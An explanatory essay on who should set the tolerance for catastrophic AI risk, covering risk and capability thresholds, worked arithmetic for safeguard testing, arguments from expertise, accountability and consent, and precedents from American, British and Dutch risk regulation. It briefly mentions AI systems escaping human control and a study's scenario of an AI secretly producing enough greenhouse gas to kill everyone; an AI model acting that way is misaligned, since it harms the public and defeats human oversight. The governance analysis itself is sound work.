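# Who sets the tolerance for catastrophic AI risk: developers, regulators, legislatures, courts or the public

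## What it means to set a tolerance for catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that an advanced AI system causes, or helps somebody to cause, mass deaths or comparable damage. The scenarios that researchers discuss most are attacks with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and systems that escape human control. Much of this risk depends on a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make most of these decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company that goes ahead necessarily accepts some level of risk. Somebody has therefore judged, openly or not, that the remaining risk is small enough. Developers, legislatures, regulatory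 agencies, courts and the public all have some claim to make that judgement.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable. Each company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by other factors. Much of the confusion about who sets the tolerance comes from treating these different kinds of threshold as the same.

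### From an estimate to a capability threshold

The word "risk" has several technical meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the oldest quantitative one is the probability of an unwanted event. Another is the expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is 0.01 expected deaths a year. From here on, "risk estimate" means a factual judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

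A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a decision-maker will accept. It becomes a risk threshold when it is stated as a probability and severity. American aviation sets one for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, which should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Where severity is hard to quantify, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the probability to a described scenario instead. Its example is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

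A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, for instance the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. It does not specify a probability. Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test what a model can do, whereas the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. The terms are used loosely, and Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

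In principle, a decision-maker weighs estimates of the risk against the benefits and the cost of safeguards, then sets a tolerance and writes it down as a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model by tracing the steps from an AI model's abilities to a harm and estimating the probability of each step. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold without added safeguards. Campos and colleagues turn the result into pairs of measurable limits, so that if a model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. Fixing any two of tolerance, ability and safeguards determines the third.

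In practice, companies often set capability thresholds without first setting a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues (2024) found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and hardly asked how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes capability thresholds as the usual criterion for accepting risk, often with little attention to outside factors such as who might attack. Without a risk threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a capability threshold is strict or lax.

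### Fact, value and uncertain estimates

A tolerance is a judgment about how much risk to accept, so it cannot be factually wrong in the way an estimate of the risk can. If a panel puts the chance of an attack at 1 in a million a year and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, its estimate is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. But two people who agree on the 1 in a million may disagree about whether to accept that risk for the sake of new medicines, without either having misread the evidence.

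Two risks with the same expected harm are not necessarily equally acceptable. According to *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, most people care whether someone who earns a fortune from a danger exposes himself or somebody else to it, even though the expectation value is the same. A 1 in 100 million yearly chance of a million deaths comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as the accident above, but many people would object to it more. The unit of harm is also a choice. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The total is the same, but on a scale of values centred on the individual, the single person's year is worse.

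Starr concluded from this that in a democratic society the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk, according to Khlaaf and West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse today's AI technologists of having taken over the value judgement as well. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build Starr's division into a certification scheme. An authority sets the acceptable failure probability, which they call "a normative act", and engineers then compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. Their demonstration uses an automatic braking system, where a tester can sample failures in large numbers, which isn't possible with catastrophes.

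Estimating catastrophic AI risk is hard to separate fully from setting a tolerance for it. The estimates are uncertain because there have been very few past incidents, why models fail is poorly understood, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Suppose that honest methods give anything between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. Reporting the high end will sometimes block a harmless model, while reporting the low end will sometimes let a dangerous one through. Which error is worse is a value judgment. The argument from inductive risk, in the philosophy of science, holds that how much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. An estimator who adds a safety margin or takes the worst plausible case has therefore already expressed a tolerance, probably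 without meaning to.

Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, asks analysts to identify and state such hidden values. As a partial remedy, the estimator can publish the whole range, and the decision-maker can choose beforehand which point in it to use, such as the figure that the true risk has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The decision-maker then makes the biggest value choice, but not all of them, since someone else may still have picked the scenarios and the experts. The distinction between fact and value still seems worth keeping, because better evidence can narrow the range but cannot settle how cautious to be within it.

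### Six acts in one release

"Setting the tolerance" can mean proposing a level, deciding it, translating it into tests, judging whether a particular model meets it, checking that judgement, or revising the level. To see how much each step can involve, suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and a company wants to release one new model.

A scientific advisory panel proposes the figure after looking at precedents. Real precedents for accidents with 1,000 deaths vary enormously, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. For the transport of dangerous substances, the British Health and Safety Commission treated 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The panel's figure falls between the two. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable, which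 would make the panel's figure at least 10,000 times too high. The proposal that reaches the decision-maker therefore depends heavily on which precedent the panel follows.

A numerical limit means little until the legislature that adopts it also decides which causes of death it covers, over what period, and whether it applies to each model or to all of them together. In the hypothetical case, the limit covers the risk that one release adds in a year, anywhere in the world. If twenty models are in use and each is exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year. American rocket regulators dealt with a similar problem when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, roughly the sum of the old limits.

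A standards body translates the limit into tests. To keep the arithmetic short, it models a single pathway, a biological attack. It assumes that one group every ten years makes a serious attempt using this model (0.1 attempts a year), and that real help from the model raises the chance of 1,000 deaths by 1 in 100. If *s* is the share of attempts in which the safeguards fail, then:

added risk per year = 0.1 × *s* × 0.01 = *s* / 1,000

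To keep the risk within 1 in 100,000, *s* can be no higher than 1 per cent, so the test requires safeguards that fail against at most one attacker in a hundred. The same calculation gives a capability threshold. If an AI model's help raises the chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000, the added risk stays within the limit even without safeguards.

But the figure of one attempt every ten years was a guess. If the standards body had assumed one attempt a year, the safeguards would be allowed to fail in only 0.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent if it had assumed one a century. The permitted failure rate differs a hundredfold between these assumptions, even though the legislature's tolerance is the same.

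The developer judges whether its model passes. If it stages 500 attacks on the safeguards and 3 succeed, the failure rate is 0.6 per cent, and the model passes a 1 per cent limit. But the true rate could be somewhat higher. The usual 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 1.5 per cent, and a judge who uses that bound has to fail the model. Even if every attack failed, the developer would need to stage about 300 to bring the bound down to 1 per cent. Both calculations are sound, so unless the standards body has specified which one to use, the developer chooses. The developer also chooses the attackers and how much time they get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, lists how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

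A verification organisation, a private body that the government recognises to assess AI developers or models, then checks the judgement. If it only reviews the developer's records, it finds 3 successes in 500 attempts and confirms the pass. If it brings in its own, more skilled attackers and 12 of their 500 attempts succeed, the failure rate is 2.4 per cent and the developer cannot release the model. Because a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own.

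A year later, an agency that the legislature has empowered to revise the limit reviews it. New intelligence points to three serious attempts every ten years instead of one. The agency can tighten the test so that safeguards may fail only a third of 1 per cent of the time, raise the limit to 3 in 100,000, or do nothing. Doing nothing exposes the public to the same risk as raising the limit, but nobody has to defend a new number.

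### Stated and de facto tolerance

The 1 in 100,000 in the invented case is a stated tolerance. The de facto tolerance is the level of risk that actors actually run. If the agency does nothing, a model that barely passes the old test carries a risk of 3 in 100,000, three times the stated level. The actual risk can also be lower than the stated level, for instance when a developer adds more safeguards than the test requires because it fears lawsuits.

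Campos and colleagues observe that developers who never state a tolerance still set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, though most outsiders cannot tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published policies on which risks a developer assesses and when it will add safeguards or stop. None of the twelve gave a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented a process for choosing one. OpenAI roughly quantified severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it did not give the probability of such harm that it would accept. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the company would release a model at odds of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

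The level of risk tolerated in practice can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers assess only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose the limit on marginal risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, and each of ten successive releases adds that much to the one before. Every release meets the limit, but together they add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Competition can push the baseline up faster.

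Experience is a poor guide to how far the drift has gone. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.99 per cent if the annual risk is 1 in 100,000, and still 99 per cent if it is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000.

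## Expertise, accountability and consent as grounds for deciding

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a tolerance is safe, so the choice of who sets it has to rest on grounds other than track record. The five main reasons to prefer one decision-maker to another are that it understands the hazard, answers for its decisions, has the consent of the people exposed, does not profit from the risk, and can act quickly on the best information. These reasons often support choosing different bodies.

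### Expertise

The argument from expertise rests on the factual premise that only people who understand a hazard can judge how large the risk is. Its second premise is that these people should also decide how much risk is acceptable. For frontier AI, that favours the engineers who build the models, or a specialist agency staffed by people like them.

The factual premise is mostly right, but it overstates how much specialists know. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne, expects no "doom and gloom in the next five years", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). The forecasts cover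 different periods and could both be reasonable, but there is no body of past cases to test either against.

Outsiders can also find faults in expert reasoning. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, examined a 2025 RAND Corporation study of extinction scenarios. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could commandeer so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. They didn't need computer science to ask that, although specialists are still needed to find out what a model can do.

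The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose experts put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their method is badly flawed and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall annual risk is then about 11 in a million, of which about 10 in a million comes from the possibility that the method is flawed.

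The premise that people who estimate risk well should also choose the tolerance is much weaker. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman has a 90 per cent chance of dying if the manager sends him in. If the manager vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman. An engineer who calculated these figures perfectly would have no special insight into whether sending him in is fair.

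*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. Aaronson sets his own at 2 per cent because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström notes that even a 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses", though he doesn't rule out such a risk on that basis alone. Aaronson's training helps him judge what AI might do, but it doesn't make 2 per cent the right limit for everyone else.

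### Expert agencies and lay judgement

American scholars of regulation have argued for decades about how much weight the public's view of risk deserves. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, defended expert agencies in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He argued that public alarm pushes Congress into rigid laws, and that regulators then spend heavily on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. He cited a New Hampshire toxic waste site from a case in his own court. Spending a further $9.3 million on cleanup would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants, partly protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

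The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar position on psychological grounds in *Risk and Reason* (2002). He argues that people react to a frightening outcome and neglect its probability. In one experiment he has cited, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Sunstein wants government to respond to the public's values but not to its factual mistakes, and he relies on specialists and cost-benefit analysis to distinguish the two.

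The psychologist Paul Slovic attributed the disagreement between experts and lay people more to different meanings of "risk" than to mistakes. In surveys described in his *Perception of Risk* (1987), students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Lay people's estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the technical ones, but their idea of risk also included factors such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

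The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette went further in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), arguing that experts are also prone to overconfidence and that every evaluation of risk contains value judgements. When the evidence is uncertain, she would rather block a harmless technology than permit a harmful one. She wanted several groups to commission rival analyses and the affected public to negotiate over the result.

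Sunstein replied to Slovic in 2002 that much of this supposedly richer idea of risk is ordinary error. Slovic and three co-authors answered in 2006 that Sunstein was treating people's values as blunders. Both can be right about different cases. The swamp case looks like an error, since most people would probably change their minds if they knew more about who played there. But people may remain averse to a single accident that kills a million people, however much they learn about it.

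Breyer's case is weaker for frontier AI than for toxic waste, because a specialist agency would have far less data to correct the public's estimates. But Slovic's findings don't show that lay people can judge well whether a model can help someone build a pathogen. It is more defensible to have specialists estimate the risk and let the public's values shape the tolerance, though this doesn't settle who speaks for the public.

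### Accountability

Imposing a risk on other people is an exercise of power, and the argument from accountability is that those who exercise it should be removable, or at least have to justify themselves. Legislators face elections, agency heads answer to legislators and courts, and company executives answer mainly to their boards and investors.

An argument from accountability has to require that decision-makers answer to those who bear the risk, not just that someone can remove them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, believes that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm", but that investors would immediately oust any who did so alone (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). If Russell is right, these executives are highly accountable, but to investors who would punish them for caution.

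Elected bodies come closer to that, but they have a poor record with rare and distant harms. If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a politician who ignores it has a 99.6 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term without one. Healy and Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

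AI shows signs of the same pattern. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, recounts a conversation in which Russell said that an unnamed chief executive expects no government intervention before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". This account is second-hand, and a company head has reasons to describe regulation as hopeless. TechTarget provides firmer evidence. The Trump administration's executive order on early government access to advanced models followed reports that one model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The government acted before a disaster, but only after a scare, and the access is voluntary.

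Voters' impatience is a stronger reason not to leave the tolerance for catastrophic AI risk to ordinary politics than it is to leave it to companies, whose investors may be just as impatient. A legislature can partly guard against its own neglect by requiring an agency to review the risk on fixed dates and publish its reasons. A harder problem is that elections are national. A model released in California can kill people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections.

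### Consent

The argument from consent applies to those people too. Its main premise is that nobody may expose others to a serious risk without their agreement, and its second is that AI companies have not obtained that agreement. Häggström compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

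Russell has made the same complaint about governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called it a "total dereliction of duty" to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He said that a European limit for nuclear plants was one failure in 10 million a year, while some AI companies acknowledged a 10 to 20 per cent risk of extinction. According to Mint, he concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

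His figures don't support that factor. Dividing 10 to 20 per cent by 1 in 10 million gives 1 to 2 million, and even the 60 to 70 per cent that he attributes to some engineers gives at most 7 million. He also compares an annual limit with a probability that has no stated period. Still, a 10 per cent risk spread over a century would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly 10,000 times the nuclear limit he cites. The complaint about consent therefore still holds if the companies' estimates are anywhere near right.

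A more serious difficulty is that a strict requirement of consent would forbid almost everything. Anyone could veto a neighbour's car or coal fire, and Hansson says the result would be "a society of stalemates". He still holds that each person has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, one that holds unless something outweighs it. He then tests a series of rules to find the conditions that could outweigh this right.

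Hansson rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits outweigh it, because this lets some people gain at others' expense. Requiring every risky act to give each exposed person a benefit that outweighs their risk would be too strict, since a stranger's driving does nothing for a pedestrian. He therefore allows people to expose one another to the risks of driving if everyone gains from the freedom to drive. They may also exchange different risks, as when one person lives near a factory whose product she never uses but buys goods from a factory that pollutes another town.

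A system of risk-taking might benefit everyone and still leave one class with nearly all the danger and barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore lets others impose a risk on a person only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Under this rule, someone has to justify exposing each particular person to a risk, not just show that the risk is worth taking overall.

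Frontier AI fits this rule less easily than driving does. A handful of companies impose a risk on everyone else, who cannot impose a similar risk on them. The benefits could still make this fair, for instance if new medicines reached poor countries cheaply. But a farmer who never uses AI and gets none of its medicines would carry the same risk of extinction as a shareholder. In an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, described by TechTarget, respondents said that developers, regulators and standards bodies were mainly responsible for reducing AI risks, while the general public was most likely to suffer from them.

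Hansson's rule avoids the stalemate, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a system is equitable. Häggström's answer is collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks no election has yet met these conditions. Even in such an election, the losing side would not have consented. Häggström cites Hansson's view that "informed consent" requires an individual right to opt out. A vote gives the decision democratic authority, which is weaker than consent, and does so only in the countries that hold one.

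Russell told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that companies should have to demonstrate certain safety properties before releasing a system, as they do for aircraft and medicines. A public authority would then check the system before people were exposed to its risks, but somebody would still have to decide how safe it must be.

### Interest

Under a long-standing legal principle, nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Applying this to risk assumes that profit distorts judgement. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), found that toxicologists in industry judged chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities or government did. That doesn't prove that the salary changed their minds, since people who think chemicals are safe may be more willing to join chemical companies. Either way, a company that relies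 on its own staff will tend to get a more favourable view.

An honest company would still face the wrong incentives. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, that is the most its owners can lose, so their expected loss is only $50 million. A release that earns them $100 million is therefore attractive, even if it benefits nobody else. The other $950 million of expected loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

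Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They argue that companies' activities may impose externalities, so regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to choose a threshold that is good for society as a whole. They treat thresholds that companies set for themselves as second best. They disclose that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company, though their conclusion would take power away from such companies.

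The claim about incentives is well supported, but the claim about legitimacy only compares regulators with companies. Koessler and colleagues do not show that an agency is more legitimate than a panel of citizens or the legislature that created it. They mention public consultation as a way for people to participate, and say society needs to discuss what risk it is willing to accept. This suggests that an agency's legitimacy depends partly on where it gets its instructions.

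A disinterested judge may also be hard to find. Governments want economic growth and military advantage from AI. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine has a reason to be too strict, while industry may capture an agency and make it too lax. Insiders, for their part, sometimes speak against their own interest. Franzen reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Independence is therefore a matter of degree, but a frontier developer that sets its own limit is among the least independent judges.

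### Speed and access to information

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they see test results first and can halt a training run at once. An outside body has to obtain the results, understand them and follow its procedures before it can act, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one under review.

The information gap and the delay can both be reduced. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to submit detailed estimates and their reasoning, although checking these would take considerable effort and expertise. Governments can also act quickly when sufficiently alarmed. According to Gilman, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

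People who alone know about a risk can also end up deciding whether to take it, even if they have no other claim to decide. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, they thought it very unlikely, but their later written report still called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead, and wartime secrecy kept almost everyone else from knowing that there was a question to decide. The physicists were probably the best people to estimate the risk, but that doesn't explain why they and their superiors should have accepted it for everyone.

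Speed matters much more for applying a tolerance than for choosing one. A legislature or agency can spend a year deciding on a limit of 1 in 100,000, and a developer can then check each new model against it in days. According to Koessler and colleagues, choosing the limit beforehand also helps because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. Developers' speed is a good reason to let them stop a dangerous model without waiting for permission, but not to let them set the limit.

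Each of the five arguments supplies a test for any institution that claims the decision.

| Test | Question to ask | Bodies it tends to favour | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can it understand the hazard and check the estimates? | Developers, specialist agencies | Knowing the odds does not settle what odds others should bear |
| Answerability | Can the people exposed remove it or make it justify itself? | Legislatures, agencies under their control | Elections rarely punish neglect of rare harms, and foreigners have no vote |
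| Consent | Have the people exposed agreed, or at least received a fair share of the benefits? | Voters, citizens' panels, legislatures | A veto for each person would forbid almost everything |
| Independence | Does it avoid profiting from the risk it judges? | Courts, well-protected agencies | Few well-informed bodies have no stake at all |
| Speed | Can it get the facts and act before harm occurs? | Developers | Matters for applying a limit more than for choosing it |

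## Who fixed tolerable risk for nuclear power, hazardous plants, floods and aircraft

Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, floods and aircraft can kill many people at once, and different bodies have decided how much of that risk to accept. Appointed commissioners decided for nuclear power in the United States, and a safety regulator did so in Britain. Dutch ministers and legislators set limits for hazardous plants and floods, while engineers and aviation authorities set one for aircraft. Most of them had something that nobody yet has for frontier AI, such as an accident record or the power to refuse a licence.

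### American nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase and left its meaning to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), created in 1974. For two decades regulators licensed reactors without estimating how much risk remained. Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that no method for doing so existed until 1975. Regulators instead assumed severe hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection against them.

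In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. In October 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews reactor safety for the NRC, offered trial numbers, using coal as a yardstick. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than 2.

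The committee also wanted to count large accidents more heavily than small ones. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so one accident with 1,000 deaths counted as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade association, suggested that serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, which matched the committee's goal for core melts.

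The NRC held two workshops in 1981 for industry, public interest groups and academics. It published a proposal for comment in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years from 1983. In August 1986 the commissioners adopted the final version as a policy statement. Its main goal is that people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". To make this measurable, the commissioners decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average nearby person's risk of sudden accidental death, and that a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer. Under an industry method that the NRC later endorsed, these limits are about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

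The commissioners reasoned that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern if it added only 0.1 per cent to their risk. But they conceded that a larger addition would not necessarily be significant, so the exact figure was a value judgement.

The two objectives limit the risk to each person, not the size of an accident. A plant near a large town can meet them as easily as one in a desert, although an accident near the town could kill far more people. The advisory committee had pointed this out about the cancer objective in 1985, but the commissioners did not adopt the committee's extra weighting for large accidents. They also set no objective for contaminated land, and in 2013, after the Fukushima accident, declined to reconsider this.

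The policy statement does not bind plant operators, who must comply with the NRC's regulations instead. In 1990 the commissioners refused to define adequate protection through the safety goals, preferring to judge each plant and site separately. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the statement was "not a regulation" but had shaped how the NRC analyses backfits, which are new requirements for plants that already have a licence. The NRC may impose a backfit that goes beyond adequate protection only if it substantially increases safety and justifies its cost. NRC staff use the safety goals to screen proposed backfits, so the goals can also be a reason not to require further safety improvements.

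Turning the goals into working tests also affected how much risk was tolerated. The 1986 statement proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. According to the NRC history, staff concluded in 1993 that any definition of "large" would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop trying to define it. For existing reactors, the staff instead used a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage and a 1 in 10 chance that the containment building then fails. Together these figures allow one containment failure every 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the guideline allowed a large release.

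The policy statement has not changed since 1986, and the commissioners rejected a revision in 2001. But in 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write rules for new kinds of reactor, which reopened the question of whether the numbers should be binding. NRC staff held in 2021 that the rules had to include the health objectives, according to a comment to the agency from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power. The commissioners overruled the staff in March 2024. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) records the commissioners' instruction that each applicant must propose its own measure of a plant's total risk. An NRC table of edits to the draft gives as a reason that the goals were meant for reactors in general, not individual plants.

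The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* described a stakeholder consensus for removing the 1986 objectives. But NRC (2026), the agency's reply to public comments on the later draft, includes one request to restore them and another for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. The NRC answered that the objectives were one acceptable approach and that applicants could propose others.

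The new rules took effect on 29 April 2026. They also let applicants argue for building a reactor in a more densely populated area, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In July the NRC proposed removing from its radiation rules the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the dose limits, Nuclear News reported in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). If operators respond by doing less to reduce exposure, the risk tolerated in practice will rise even though the dose limits stay the same.

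### The Sizewell inquiry and the British regulator

Britain's figures for tolerable risk grew out of a dispute over Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, held a public inquiry from 1983 to 1985 at which objectors could question the Board and its regulator.

Layfield recommended approval, but he also asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (HSE, 1988) quotes his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", though he thought people had too little information. He had also noticed, as HSE later acknowledged, that the company's own design criteria differed from the principles used by the government's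 nuclear inspectors.

The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987, almost a year before the regulator, the HSE, published its paper on what risk it considered tolerable in February 1988. A government spokesman called the paper "a contribution to public discussion" (Hansard, *HL Deb 16 March 1988*). A minister said that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE, planned to form its own view after receiving comments (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 March 1988*).

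The HSE published a revised version in 1992. It set the maximum tolerable risk to a member of the public from any large industrial plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, with a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. The HSE regarded a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the upper and lower levels, the operator had to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

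The figures were guidance, and Parliament never voted on them, though its Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 had already imposed a general duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ministers also kept some distance from the figures. Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1989* records that when an MP asked whether the energy secretary would submit evidence on tolerable risk to the next nuclear inquiry, at Hinkley Point, a junior minister said no and noted that the HSE had given evidence. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* reports that other regulators adopted the approach. In 2001 the HSE extended it to industrial risks generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

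The guidelines Layfield wanted were published, but they were not strongly based on public opinion. Officials chose the figures, and the public could comment on them afterwards. People who respond to a consultation on reactor safety are also unlikely to be typical of the country. But the inquiry, unlike the NRC's workshops, made a regulator explain itself under questioning by people who lived near the proposed plant.

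### Dutch limits for plants and floods

The Netherlands went further and turned risk figures into law. Its environment ministry developed limits for hazardous installations in the 1980s, partly to decide how close homes could be to sites storing liquefied petroleum gas. In 1989 the government put them before parliament in a policy paper, *Omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing with Risks"). The paper started from the lowest death rate of any age group, roughly 1 in 10,000 a year among children of about 10 to 14. It concluded that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1 per cent to that risk, which gives a limit of 1 in a million a year for anyone living nearby.

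A separate limit covered group risk, the chance that one accident kills many people. If *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, the limit was:

*F* = 1 / (1,000 × *N*²)

The limit for an accident with at least 10 deaths was therefore once in 100,000 years, and for one with at least 1,000 deaths, once in a billion years. Because the formula squares *N*, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. The American advisory committee had proposed a much weaker aversion to catastrophe.

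For years these limits were policy, and local authorities had some freedom in applying them. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede and killed 23 people. The government then issued a decree in 2004 that made the individual limit binding for permits and for new housing near hazardous plants. The group limit became an "orientation value", which local authorities could exceed if they justified their decision. Environmental legislation in force since 2024 keeps the individual limit binding but largely replaces the group limit with mapped zones in which authorities must consider extra protection.

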